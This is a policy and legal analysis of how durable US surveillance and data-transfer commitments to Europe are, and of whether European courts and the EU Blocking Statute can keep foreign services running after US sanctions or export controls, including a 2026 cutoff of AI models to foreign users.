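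The second time, the United States offered more. President Obama had extended some privacy protections to foreigners in a 2014 directive, and the State Department agreed to appoint the ombudsperson. In *Schrems II* the Court of Justice tested these promises for proportionality, which requires the law itself to limit an intrusion to what is strictly necessary. Section 702 did not do this for foreigners, and Obama's directive gave them no rights they could enforce in court. Mondaq's *The General Court Upholds the EU-US Data Privacy Framework* also stresses the lack of effective redress. The ombudsperson reported to the secretary of state, had no firm protection against dismissal and could not issue binding orders to the intelligence agencies.

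Neither judgment found that the United States had broken its promises. The promises were too weak to begin with, so the two annulments are better evidence of what a promise must contain than of how long one lasts. Obama's directive stayed in force throughout President Trump's first term, but the ombudsperson's post had no permanent holder from January 2017 until June 2019.

The annulments also didn't stop data transfers, which most companies continued under standard contractual clauses. In May 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion and ordered it to suspend its transfers, but the Commission adopted the third adequacy decision in July, before the suspension took effect.

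### How Section 702 works

Under Section 702, a court approves the rules for surveillance, and intelligence officers choose the targets. According to the Congressional Research Service, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence first write a certification that sets out how agencies will select targets, handle Americans' data and search what they have collected. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which normally sits in secret, reviews the certification and can approve it for up to a year. The government can then direct a provider to help it collect the communications of particular targets.

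Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, a target must be a foreigner whom the agency reasonably believes to be abroad, and the purpose must be to obtain foreign intelligence. The agency does not need to suspect the person of anything. For ordinary surveillance under the same Act, officials must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. A European trade official could be a target under Section 702 merely for knowing what the EU plans to offer in a negotiation. The statute covers companies that provide remote computing, which probably includes those that run chatbots.

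A provider may contest a directive in the surveillance court. It risks a fine of $250,000 a day if it refuses to comply, as Michigan Public reported. The government had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), up from about 246,000 in 2022.

### Executive Order 14086 and the review court

President Biden signed Executive Order 14086 in October 2022 in response to *Schrems II*. It applies to Section 702 and to the agencies' own tapping of foreign networks. The order lists the purposes for which the agencies may collect communications, such as countering terrorism or understanding foreign governments' intentions, and forbids others, such as suppressing dissent or giving American companies a competitive advantage. Collection must be necessary for an approved purpose and proportionate to it. The president can add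 purposes, and may keep an addition secret if publishing it would endanger national security.

The order also created a complaints procedure. A doctor in Lyon who thinks an American agency has unlawfully obtained her messages can complain to the French data protection authority, and she doesn't have to prove that anyone collected them. The authority forwards her complaint to Washington, where a civil liberties officer under the director of national intelligence investigates and can order the agencies to correct any violation.

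If the doctor is dissatisfied, she can apply to the Data Protection Review Court. Three judges examine the classified record, and a special advocate with security clearance argues for her interests. The judges' decision binds the agencies. The doctor receives only a standard answer, that the review either found no violation or ordered a remedy, so she never learns whether anyone was watching her. Europeans had apparently made no complaints under this procedure by the Commission's first review of the framework in October 2024.

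Despite its name, the court is part of the Justice Department. Christakis, Propp and Swire give two reasons for this design in *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data-transfer redress mechanism*. Ordinary federal courts can hear a case only if the plaintiff shows a concrete injury, which is nearly impossible for someone who doesn't know whether she was under surveillance. A statute creating a special court would have led to a lawsuit over whether Congress could protect its judges from dismissal.

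The Biden administration therefore used a regulation. Under it, the attorney general appoints judges from outside the executive branch for fixed, renewable terms and does not supervise their daily work. The attorney general may remove them only for reasons such as misconduct or incapacity.

### Latombe's challenge

Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament acting as a private citizen, asked the EU's General Court, which sits below the Court of Justice, to annul the 2023 adequacy decision. According to SCL's *EU General Court rejects legal challenge to EU-US data transfer framework*, he argued that the review court was not truly independent and that American agencies collected data in bulk without proper oversight.

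The General Court ruled against him on 3 September 2025. Lewis Silkin's *Transatlantic trouble* (2025) reports that the General Court found enough safeguards in the executive order and the regulation to guarantee the review court's independence and impartiality. Christakis and his co-authors say that the substance of the judges' protections mattered more to the General Court than whether Congress had enacted them, because European law requires equivalent safeguards rather than identical institutions. On bulk collection, the General Court held that *Schrems II* required at least judicial review afterwards, but not prior approval by a judge.

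One answer to the objection that a president can revoke an executive order is that the European Commission must keep watching American law and can suspend or repeal its decision allowing data transfers to the United States. This is reasonable if the Commission is willing to act. But the Commission has approved such transfers three times, and a repeal would disrupt thousands of European companies that send data there.

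The General Court also judged the framework as it stood in 2023, so it did not consider anything the second Trump administration had done. EU Law Analysis (2025) calls this a departure from earlier rulings of the Court of Justice, which took later events into account. EU courts usually decide direct challenges like Latombe's on the facts at the time of adoption, whereas the two *Schrems* cases reached the Court of Justice as references from Irish judges. The Court of Justice's choice of approach could decide the appeal, because the strongest arguments against the framework now concern events since 2025.

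Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025. The notice on EUR-Lex (2025) lists Ireland and the United States as parties alongside the Commission, so the United States, the home state, is now defending its promises before a foreign court. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, and no hearing date or advocate general's opinion appears to have been announced.

The Court of Justice could avoid the main issue by ruling that Latombe was not entitled to sue. A direct challenger must show that the decision affects him individually, and Bird & Bird's *EU-US Data Privacy Framework Survives Legal Challenge* notes that the General Court never decided whether he was entitled to sue. Joe Jones, a privacy specialist quoted by the Cross-Border Data Forum, expects the judges to think the matter too important to dismiss on that ground. He adds that they have reversed the advocate general's conclusion in data-transfer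 cases, so even a published opinion would not reliably predict the result.

### The privacy board

The framework also relies on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a bipartisan American panel that checks whether the intelligence agencies follow the executive order and whether the complaints procedure works. On 21 January 2025, the day after Trump returned to office, a White House official asked two of its Democratic members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, to resign within two days. They refused and were dismissed, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025). The chair was already leaving, so only one member, a Republican, remained, and The Record reported that the board could no longer open or close projects.

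A federal judge ruled in May 2025 that the dismissals were unlawful and ordered the two members reinstated. The D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended that order in July. In October it put the appeal on hold to await the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* (Bloomberg Law, *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir*, 2025).

Noll thinks *Slaughter* should not settle the members' case, because the members say the president violated an executive order as well as a statute. But the D.C. Circuit described the issue as whether Congress had restricted the president's power to remove them, which is much closer to what the Supreme Court later decided.

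### Trump v. Slaughter

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without giving a reason. Congress had allowed removal only for cause, and the Court had upheld that limit in 1935. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must be able to remove the officials who use it.

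The FTC enforces the privacy commitments American companies make under the framework. European law requires data protection supervisors, even those that oversee only private companies, to be independent of government. Schrems's campaign group, noyb, counted 259 places where the 2023 adequacy decision relies on the FTC. The group called on the Commission to withdraw the decision in an orderly way and announced a lawsuit, which it expected to take two or three years.

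Christakis and his co-authors leave the FTC problem open but argue that the review court is unaffected. They say *Slaughter* limits what Congress can impose on a president but does not stop the executive from limiting itself. In the Watergate case *United States v. Nixon*, the Supreme Court held that a Justice Department regulation binds the executive for as long as it remains in force. The *Slaughter* majority also left open the question of judges in specialised courts outside the regular judiciary and did not overrule decisions that allow job protection for some lower-ranking officials.

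In 2022 these three authors proposed basing the review court on an executive order and a regulation, so they are defending their own design. The Congressional Research Service is more cautious about their last point, because it thinks the reasoning in *Slaughter* may also call into question the protection of lower-ranking officials. But noyb goes too far in treating the review court's independence as already gone, because nobody has repealed the regulation or, as far as is known, dismissed a judge in breach of it.

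Watergate also shows that such a regulation may give little protection when it is most needed. In October 1973 the acting attorney general, Robert Bork, dismissed the special prosecutor Archibald Cox, although a regulation allowed removal only for extraordinary improprieties. Bork repealed the regulation three days later. A judge ruled the dismissal illegal, but Cox didn't get his job back.

Christakis and his co-authors say that the Justice Department could repeal the review court's regulation only through a public, reasoned procedure. But the department issued the regulation in 2022 without first inviting public comment, so the repeal procedure might be short. A president could revoke the executive order with a signature.

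The two sides also disagree about how much damage an annulment over the FTC would do. Christakis and his co-authors expect companies to move to standard contractual clauses, because the executive order protects data however it reached the United States. According to noyb, those companies have to assess American law themselves, and their assessments usually rely on the same weakened oversight bodies.

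Noll suggests that Trump could solve the FTC problem with another executive order, promising not to interfere with the officials who handle European data. The FTC's independence would then have the same legal basis as the review court's. Noll calls that basis precarious and thinks the solution would require good faith that is in short supply.

### Section 702 after its lapse

Collection continued after Section 702 lapsed in June 2026, because the law lets existing certifications and directives run until they expire. The Brennan Center, an American legal institute, says Congress planned for such a lapse. Providers keep their legal immunity for complying, and the surveillance court can still compel them. That court also enforced a directive after an earlier surveillance law expired in 2008.

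Congress had not renewed Section 702 by 4 December. The current approval reportedly runs until 17 March 2027. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to attach renewal to the annual defence bill before the new Congress sits. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, warned that if Congress waited, it would pass "a very different 702" next year. Senator Ron Wyden opposes renewal without major reforms and told Sledge that he had never felt so close to achieving them (*Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026).

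Those reforms would do little for the doctor in Lyon. The main dispute is over whether agencies need a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' communications, and she is not American. She might gain most if Congress did nothing, because once the certification expired, the government would generally need an individual court order, based on probable cause, to target her through an American provider.

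But the agencies could also collect more by tapping foreign networks themselves, without the surveillance court's approval. In June, two senior Republican senators urged the administration to find other ways to collect the intelligence it might lose and, if necessary, to draft an executive order authorising them.

### Durable restraint or repeated failure

The first reason to think U.S. restraint will last is that its promises have become much stronger. In 2000 Washington made an exception for national security, but by 2022 it had limited surveillance and created judges who could give the agencies binding orders. Biden's order on espionage was still in force in summer 2026, although Schrems had doubted in January 2025 that an order "forced upon the U.S. by the EU" would survive Trump's logic (Fortune, 2025). Trump revoked dozens of Biden's other orders on his first day, including the one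 on AI testing.

The evidence that such promises repeatedly fail is that the Commission twice declared US data protection adequate and was wrong both times. Even now, Europeans depend on an executive order that the next president could repeal, as Chavez acknowledges in arguing for statutory limits. American agencies kept collecting data throughout, and the order plainly didn't make surveillance of foreigners rarer, since the number of Section 702 targets rose by about 42 per cent in the three years after Biden signed it. This rise doesn't prove that the collection was disproportionate, because a proportionate programme can grow if threats do.

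The written rules have lasted better than their oversight arrangements. Obama's directive remained in force while nobody permanently held the ombudsperson's post, and Biden's order remained in force while the privacy board had one member. A host state negotiating over AI should therefore ask who will check that the United States keeps its promises and who can dismiss that person. *Slaughter* makes these questions harder to settle by statute. Chavez notes that a law would need to protect the adjudicators as well as the rules, and Congress may now have less power to protect the adjudicators.

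The comparison with AI cutoffs is weaker than it looks. The US government improved its promises on data because the EU's Court of Justice could make it harder for companies like Meta and Microsoft to transfer European data to the United States. The court could do this by annulling a Commission decision, even though it cannot give orders to the National Security Agency. It had no comparable decision to annul in June, when Lutnick cut off foreign users of Fable 5.

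Under the EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, the Commission would have to approve the United States before American-owned providers could reach the third assurance level. A European competitor might challenge that approval in court, much as Latombe challenged the adequacy decision. Since approval depends on an adequacy decision, a victory for Latombe could also shut American cloud companies out of that level. These rulings would reduce American providers' sales, but they would not restore access to a model that had been switched off.

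When a court strikes down a data agreement, companies on both sides lose business, and both governments have negotiated a replacement each time. A cutoff of AI services also costs American companies revenue, which may have helped bring Fable 5 back. But the home state decides when a cutoff begins and ends, and a host state has no agreement whose loss would force Washington to negotiate.

Washington could bind itself by regulation, the legal form used for the review court, to give allies notice before a cutoff. That rule would be less protected from sudden repeal than the court's regulation. The Export Control Reform Act exempts the Commerce Department's actions under it from the usual public comment requirement and from the general statute on court review of agency decisions. So the department could probably withdraw the notice rule and issue a cutoff order on the same day.

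A promise about cutoffs would be easier to rely on than one about surveillance in that a breach would be easier to detect. The doctor in Lyon may never learn whether an agency read her messages, whereas a hospital would know within minutes that its model had stopped working, and so would the public. But the hospital would need a decision the same day. The General Court accepted review after the fact as sufficient for surveillance, and Latombe's case has already lasted more than three years.

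## Whether a host state can order a service to continue

A judge in the host state can act within days, without the home state appearing in court, because the judge usually has jurisdiction over the company that sells the service locally. European courts and governments have several times ordered such a company to continue despite an American ban. These orders worked best when the company already had what it needed to complete the work.

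### An administrator for Fruehauf-France

In the mid-1960s, during a US embargo on China, the French truck maker Berliet ordered trailers and other equipment from Fruehauf-France for export to China. American shareholders linked to Fruehauf Corporation of Detroit held most of Fruehauf-France, according to Quimbee's *Fruehauf Corp. v. Massardy*. The US authorities began investigating the sale under the Trading with the Enemy Act, and the American shareholders told Fruehauf-France to cancel it. Berliet refused to release Fruehauf-France from the contract.

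The subsidiary's French directors, among them Massardy, went to the local commercial court, which appointed an administrator to run the company for three months and complete the sale. The Paris Court of Appeal upheld the appointment in May 1965. It reasoned that breaking the contract could ruin the company and put more than 600 people out of work, and that the company's interests came before those of its majority shareholders.

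The US Treasury then dropped the matter. Its rule bound the Detroit company because that company controlled the French one, and the appointment of an administrator who answered to a French court had ended that control. The appointment therefore saved the sale and freed the Detroit company from liability.

An administrator running Anthropic's European subsidiary could not have freed the company in the same way in June 2026, because Anthropic would still have needed an export licence for Fable 5.

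### The Siberian pipeline

After Poland's government declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan banned American companies from supplying a pipeline that was to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), the ban kept General Electric from exporting rotors for the compressors that European companies were building. In June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to American companies' foreign subsidiaries and to foreign companies that made oil and gas equipment under American licences.

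The ban could apply to the licensees through their own contracts. A second report by the Congressional Research Service (1982) explains that since the early 1950s, anyone buying or licensing American technology had been required to agree to follow American rules when reselling the technology or products made with it. Cloud and AI contracts now commonly contain similar clauses.

The European Communities' *Comments on the U.S. Regulations Concerning Trade with the U.S.S.R* (1982) called the extension "unlawful under international law". An accompanying note, quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *EC says US pipeline ban afoul of international law* (1982), questioned whether technological links with American firms were useful if the US administration could nullify contracts at any time. Customers of Fable 5 had the same complaint in 2026.

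European governments then ordered companies to deliver. A 1980 British law let ministers forbid compliance with foreign measures that damaged British trade. The trade minister, Peter Rees, told Parliament that the government had made an order under this law on 30 June (Hansard, 1982). Britain later told the engineering company John Brown to ship its turbines. France forced the French subsidiary of Dresser Industries, a Dallas company, to ship compressors.

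The United States punished the companies that obeyed their host states. The Commerce Department barred Dresser France from receiving American exports once the compressors had left, according to a newspaper report in the archive Papers Past. It did the same to Creusot-Loire, a French company it accused of helping. Officials planned a lighter penalty for John Brown. In another report on Papers Past, one official said a full ban "could destroy the firm, and the British are good allies".

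A Dutch court meanwhile rejected the American legal claim in *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV*, decided on 17 September 1982. Sensor, a Dutch subsidiary of a Houston company, had agreed to supply a French buyer with geophones, instruments that detect underground vibrations, for use in the Soviet Union, but refused to deliver them because of the embargo. The judge considered the grounds on which the United States might claim to bind the company. It could not rely on nationality because a treaty between the two countries treated a company formed under Dutch law as Dutch. The judge also thought that the embargo served American foreign policy rather than protecting the country's security, and that the sale had no direct effect inside the United States. He ordered Sensor to deliver the geophones under threat of a daily fine. The judgment is good authority against an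 order based on who owns a subsidiary, but it offers much less guidance on one based on a model's American origin.

Reagan lifted the sanctions on 13 November. *Reagan Pipeline Sanctions* (2017) finds little progress in Poland to justify this. Reagan presented the decision as part of an agreement with the allies on trade with the Soviet bloc, but France denied having joined the agreement. He more likely lifted the sanctions because they were dividing the alliance without stopping the pipeline. The CIA's *Outlook for the Siberia-to-Western Europe Natural Gas Pipeline* predicted that a French company, Alsthom-Atlantique, would probably make 40 rotors to General Electric's design under an existing contract. The agency expected the Soviet Union to have much difficulty only if it had to rely on its own resources.

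Europe therefore had finished equipment at the docks and a factory that could make the missing part. The equivalent in June 2026 would have been a European company with its own copy of Fable 5 and engineers who could run it.

### The EU Blocking Statute

In 1996, after Congress tightened the American embargo on Cuba, the EU turned this kind of resistance into a standing law. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 2271/96* (1996), usually called the Blocking Statute, forbids people and companies in the EU to comply, by act or deliberate omission, with the foreign laws listed in its annex. It applies to any company incorporated in the EU, so it binds an American developer's Irish subsidiary but not the American parent.

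European courts may not enforce foreign judgments based on a listed law. A business that loses money because of such a law can sue whoever caused the loss, and a court can order the sale of the defendant's assets in the EU, including shares in a European subsidiary. Each member state sets its own penalties for breaking the ban.

A company can apply to the European Commission for permission to obey the foreign law, but it must show that disobeying would seriously damage its own interests or the EU's. A committee of member states considers the Commission's draft decision. According to Lupicinio's *Judgment of the Court of Justice on Case C-124/20, Bank Melli Iran*, the appeal court in Hamburg understood that the Commission grants permission sparingly and that a mere risk of economic loss is not enough.

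The Hamburg case concerned communications services. In 2018 the United States restored its sanctions on Iran, and the EU added them to the annex. Telekom Deutschland, whose parent group earned about half its turnover in the United States, then ended all its contracts with the German branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian state bank, early and without giving reasons. A lower court ordered Telekom to keep serving the bank only until the ordinary notice period ended. The bank appealed, and the Hamburg court asked the EU's Court of Justice what the statute required.

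The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-124/20 Bank Melli Iran* (2021) strengthened the customer's position. The ban on obeying listed laws applies even if no American official has given the company an order, and a customer can rely on it in an ordinary civil suit. A company may still end a contract without explanation, but if it appears to have been obeying a listed law, it has to prove that it wasn't. If it can't, a national court may annul the termination.

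However, the annulment must not cause the company disproportionate losses. Judges have to weigh the statute's purpose against the likelihood and size of those losses, and may also consider the company's failure to ask the Commission for permission. De Waard (2022), in *EU court addresses Blocking Statute's Catch-22, but important questions remain*, thinks this somewhat eases the dilemma of companies that want to leave. The more a company depends on the United States, the better its excuse for obeying American law, so a subsidiary that gets its only product from an American parent has about as good an excuse as possible.

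Many companies have left without testing whether the law could stop them. The French oil company Total withdrew from a large Iranian gas project in August 2018, the month the updated statute took effect, and SWIFT, which is Belgian, disconnected Iranian banks that November. De Brauw's *Terminating contracts due to US sanctions* (2019) reported no significant enforcement of the statute in the Netherlands and similar hesitation to enforce it elsewhere. American authorities enforced their sanctions strictly, so many companies that could not obey both laws chose to break the European one.

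### Accounting software for Cuba

The exception De Brauw wrote about involved software. Exact, a company in Delft, had supplied accounting programs to Cuban state enterprises since 1996 through PAM, a distributor in Curaçao. In March 2019, as the American investment firm KKR was taking it over, Exact ended the arrangement with immediate effect. According to Farnon, Exact shut PAM out of its portals and refused to issue new licence keys.

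A court in The Hague ordered Exact to resume service. Exact argued that it had to follow its new owner's instructions, but the court held that Exact, not its customer, bore the risk of the owner's exposure to American law. Computable's *Exact mag levering op Cuba niet zomaar staken* (2019) adds that the judge thought even six months' notice would be too short, given how slowly Cuban regulation moves. Dutch customs were also reportedly investigating Exact under the Blocking Statute, apparently the first such investigation in the Netherlands.

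An AI customer could not count on the same result. Exact had no written contract for the Cuban market, whereas an AI provider's terms may expressly let it suspend a service to comply with export controls. Exact was also a Dutch company that had written its own program. It could generate keys and updates in Delft, and the only obstacle was its owner's wishes.

### The bank that lost its cloud

The United States sanctioned Amsterdam Trade Bank, a solvent Dutch bank with a Russian parent, in April 2022. Microsoft soon cut off the bank's email and other systems. Amazon gave notice that it would withdraw its cloud storage, and other suppliers and banks stopped dealing with the bank, according to GTR's *Solvent but bankrupt*. The bank went bankrupt on 22 April. Its court-appointed trustees complained that Microsoft could have taken a month to cut it off, Computable reported.

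The trustees needed the bank's records to wind it up. They set up a foundation to hold the data so suppliers would not have to deal with a sanctioned bank. Amazon accepted this and agreed to release 44 terabytes. Microsoft refused, saying the trustees should first ask the American and European authorities for an exemption.

On 3 May an Amsterdam judge ordered Microsoft's Irish company to open the records within 48 hours and not to delete anything, with penalties of €10 million a day up to €100 million. *Russia sanctions impacting insolvencies* (Wessels, 2023) explains that the judge thought exemptions would take months and that Microsoft was unlikely to be breaking the sanctions. Two days later a trustee said a deal was close and he didn't expect a fine. *Het recht van de curator op ongehinderde toegang tot digitale administratie* (VBK, 2022) suggests that Microsoft may have waited for a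 court order so that it could justify itself to the sanctions authorities afterwards.

The Dutch order is encouraging for a hospital that wants its patient notes back from a provider that has switched off its model, but it gave the trustees access only to old records and did not restore the bank's cloud service. The judge also relied on the low legal risk to Microsoft, whereas a judge asked to order Anthropic to restore Fable 5 would have had to consider a letter threatening the company with criminal penalties for doing so.

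### What an administrator could keep running

Suppose a French court had put an administrator in charge of an American AI developer's French subsidiary on the evening of the June order. The administrator would control the subsidiary's staff, premises, bank accounts and contracts. She could tell employees to ignore instructions from the parent company in San Francisco, preserve the hospital's files and help it move to another provider. She could also keep an open-weight model running on computers the subsidiary owned or rented.

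German regulators did something similar in April 2022, when they forbade the Frankfurt subsidiary of VTB, a Russian state bank, to follow its parent's instructions. GTR reported that the subsidiary said this should let borrowers and suppliers keep dealing with it as normal. A bank subsidiary can keep its loans and deposits without its parent. An AI subsidiary may have only sales and support staff, in which case its administrator would take over a contract to supply Fable 5 but would not have the model.

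If the subsidiary did have a working copy, the court could forbid anyone to erase it. How long the copy stayed useful would depend on the keys, updates and engineers that the parent kept elsewhere. The administrator could not make the parent send them, and Americans on her staff might be prosecuted in the United States for helping.

A Dutch court ran into this limit in October 2025, when it suspended the Chinese chief executive of Nexperia, a chipmaker in Nijmegen, and put nearly all its shares under an administrator. China blocked exports from the company's plant in Dongguan, which packages most of its chips, and legal control of the parent company did not get those chips out of China. Carmakers warned of shortages.

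Courts are also reluctant to order a company to do something it cannot do. De Brauw cites a German savings bank that successfully refused to maintain a customer's account because the other banks it relied on might not cooperate, for fear of American sanctions. An AI subsidiary could make a stronger version of that argument if its parent had switched off the model.

A cloud company might be a better target for a court order than the developer's own subsidiary. Amazon, for example, runs some of Anthropic's models in its European data centres, so a court could order Amazon's European company to keep an installed model running. But Amazon is American too, and PYMNTS reported that its customers lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June along with everyone else.

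### Whether the Blocking Statute covers an order like the one in June

The statute did not cover the June order. Its annex, in the consolidated text of August 2018, lists only American measures on Cuba and Iran, and the Commission does not appear to have added AI export controls since. The annex lists a rule against re-exporting American goods, technology and services to Iran, so the statute's design does not exclude export controls.

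The Commission can itself add a law to the annex of the EU blocking statute, but Parliament and the Council then have two months to object and can extend that period by four more. In 2018 the updated annex took effect three months after the United States left the Iran nuclear deal. Lutnick's controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so a listing would have to be in place beforehand to be of any use in a similar emergency.

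A listing would also be hard to draft. The Commission can list "laws, regulations or other legislative instruments", and a letter to one company probably is not one. It could instead list the American rules behind the letter, and the letter would then count as an action based on them. But one of those rules is meant to keep technology from Russian and Chinese military intelligence, and the EU is unlikely to want to forbid European companies to comply with that. The listing would have to separate that use of the rule from its use against allies.

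Even a well-drafted listing would bind only the European subsidiary, and Anthropic in San Francisco could still switch off the model. The right to damages might matter more, since it can reach a foreign company's assets in Europe. A bank that lost business during a cutoff could try to recover its losses from Anthropic. A hospital would have more trouble, because the right belongs to those engaged in international trade and related commercial activities. Either claim would punish the provider for obeying an order it could not lawfully refuse. Still, the risk of such claims might make providers lobby harder against cutoffs.

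Nobody appears to have published a proposal to extend the statute to AI or cloud services. Wilson Sonsini's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026) describes the Commission's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, which relies instead on criteria for public buyers. Critics have used the June order to argue for a tougher version. Belgium and Slovenia came closest to proposing an extension in 2025, when they called for using the statute against American sanctions on the International Criminal Court. That would forbid Microsoft's Irish subsidiary from cutting off the court's staff to comply with those sanctions, but it would not stop the parent company in the United States from doing so.

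## Whether a service can keep running after a cutoff order

Judges can rarely make a company supply something it doesn't have, so whether a service can keep running after a cutoff depends mainly on what the customer installed, copied or arranged beforehand. Providers have cut off several customers in recent years. Some got their service back within days, while others had to find a replacement.

### The prosecutor's email

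President Trump sanctioned Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, on 6 February 2025, making it illegal for American companies to provide him with services. Violators risk up to twenty years in prison and a fine of a million dollars, according to JusticeInfo's *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*. In May, *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work* (Quell 2025, Associated Press) cited court staff who said that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider.

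In a statement later that month, Microsoft (2025) said it had been in touch with the court throughout "the process that resulted in the disconnection" of the sanctioned official, and had never suspended its services to the court. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, repeated the denial to Politico, according to Techzine's *Microsoft denies having suspended any services to ICC*. The two accounts are compatible because Microsoft could disconnect one user without suspending the whole court's service.

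Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, told a committee of British MPs in February 2026 that it was "the ICC’s decision to terminate and respond to that sanction, not Microsoft’s" (Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). He compared the court to Parliament's digital service, which decides whether an MP's email works.

Microsoft later apologised to the committee and asked it to correct the record. Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*, which summarises a report in The Register, suggests that the company returned to its May 2025 wording, that it had been in contact with the court throughout and had not suspended its services. Microsoft still maintained that the court controlled its own users' access. But if, as reporting indicated, Microsoft had warned the court to cut Khan off or lose all its services, it hardly matters which of them closed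 the account.

By December 2025 the United States had sanctioned 11 officials of the International Criminal Court. Some of the judges lost their Google accounts, according to The Guardian's *Credit cards cancelled, Google accounts closed* (2026). The court itself kept its American services, but its staff could not tell what counted as forbidden "material support" for a sanctioned colleague. JusticeInfo reports that the prosecutor's office worked more slowly for the first few months and that the court backed up evidence in case Microsoft stopped serving it.

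The court has found it hard to leave American suppliers. Its prosecutors manage evidence with software from Relativity, a Chicago company, under a five-year contract worth $2.5 million. In October 2025 the court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft Office with OpenDesk, open-source software from a German state-owned company, but months later it was still working with Microsoft.

### Nayara gets its services back

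In July 2025 the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, mainly because the Russian company Rosneft owned 49.13 per cent of it, according to WorldECR (2025). Microsoft then suspended its services to Nayara. The refiner complained that it could not access its own data even though it had fully paid for its licences, according to The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025).

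Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, which issued a notice to Microsoft on 28 July. Microsoft restored the services two days later, before the scheduled hearing. Nayara then withdrew its petition (Thyagarajan, *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*), and the court left it free to return if the problem recurred.

A hospital should not expect to recover an American service after an American order as easily as Nayara could after EU sanctions. Those sanctions bind companies formed in the EU and business done there, and they don't ordinarily stop an Indian company from serving an Indian customer. Microsoft may have cut Nayara off out of caution, perhaps to protect its European subsidiaries, and could restore the service without defying its own government. If the United States orders the cutoff, the company's own executives may face prosecution for restoring the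 service.

The Nayara case also shows that a provider may cut off a customer because of sanctions from a government other than those of the home and host states. Local ownership would not have removed this risk if the local owner also did a lot of business in Europe.

### What users lost in June 2026

The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 affected customers who had done nothing to attract sanctions. Hong's *South Korea's Access to Anthropic's 'Mythos' Restricted by U.S. Export Controls* (2026) reports that South Korean agencies and companies lost access soon after joining Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for using Mythos in cyber defence. Government agencies, financial institutions and businesses in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand also lost access, according to it-daily's *U.S. Export Controls on AI Models Escalate*. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension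 Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration among customers in the cybersecurity and technology sectors.

The cutoff probably did less damage than it would have a year later. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, too short a time for a hospital to build much around it. Customers could also switch to Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, which stayed available throughout. When Fable 5's new filter blocks a request, Anthropic's system now sends it to the older Opus 4.8 instead.

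Customers got Fable 5 back at different times. Anthropic planned to restore it on its own platforms on 1 July and on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds "as quickly as possible" after that. So a hospital that bought the model through one of those clouds, perhaps to keep its data in Europe, could have waited longer than someone with a personal subscription.

### A hospital network under three kinds of order

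Suppose a network of hospitals around Lyon uses an AI model to summarise patient notes. The table gives the likely results if the United States sanctions the network, requires an export licence for the model and refuses to grant one, or forbids American companies to provide updates and support. Each order lasts a year, nobody grants an exemption, and the network has made no special preparations.

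| Order | Arrangement | First day | After a month | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions on the network | American service in a European data centre | Off | Off; other American models are unavailable too | Replaced by a non-American service |
| | American-owned sovereign cloud | May run if local staff need no help from the parent | Probably off, because repairs or billing involve the parent | Replaced by a non-American service |
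| | Local partner running an American model on isolated machines | Running | Running, unless the partner drops the network | Old model, with the partner's American supplies at risk |
| | Local company running an open-weight model | Running | Running | Running, if banks and chip suppliers still cooperate |
| Export licence for the model | American service in a European data centre | Off | Running on another of the provider's models | Running on another model |
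| | American-owned sovereign cloud | Off | Running on another of the provider's models | Running on another model |
| | Local partner running an American model on isolated machines | Works, but the partner may stop on legal advice | Works, if the partner accepts the legal risk | Old copy or a different model |
| | Local company running an open-weight model | Running | Running | Running, perhaps on a newer open model |
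| No updates or support | American service in a European data centre | Running, but nobody may repair it | Probably off after the first serious fault | Off |
| | American-owned sovereign cloud | Running | Running, with local staff fixing what they can | Doubtful, with security fixes missing |
| | Local partner running an American model on isolated machines | Running | Running | Old model, if its software keys are still valid |
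| | Local company running an open-weight model | Running | Running | Running, with ageing chip software |

Sanctions do the most damage because every American supplier has to refuse the customer, so it can't switch from Anthropic to OpenAI. Even a European subsidiary that could lawfully serve the customer would have to do so without its American parent, and few subsidiaries could manage that.

Suppliers outside the United States may also stop serving a sanctioned customer. Khan is British, and according to Quell his bank accounts in Britain were blocked too. A French company running an open-weight model on its own machines could decide that one sanctioned customer isn't worth the trouble, particularly if it needs American chips next year. The table therefore shows what these suppliers could do, and some would do less.

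An export licence requirement applies to the product, so having local staff makes almost no difference to whether the service can keep running. A health network that loses its model could switch to an older one within hours if its software allows that. Doctors would still need to check the patient summaries, because a model that leaves out a drug allergy is worse than no model. The network might reasonably go back to writing summaries by hand for a week or two while it tests the replacement.

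The isolated copy raises a harder legal question. No American can switch it off, and the partner already has the weights. But if giving someone access to a model counts as exporting it, as the government assumed in June, the partner might need a licence for each new hospital it served. Many companies would pause the service to get legal advice, and some wouldn't resume it.

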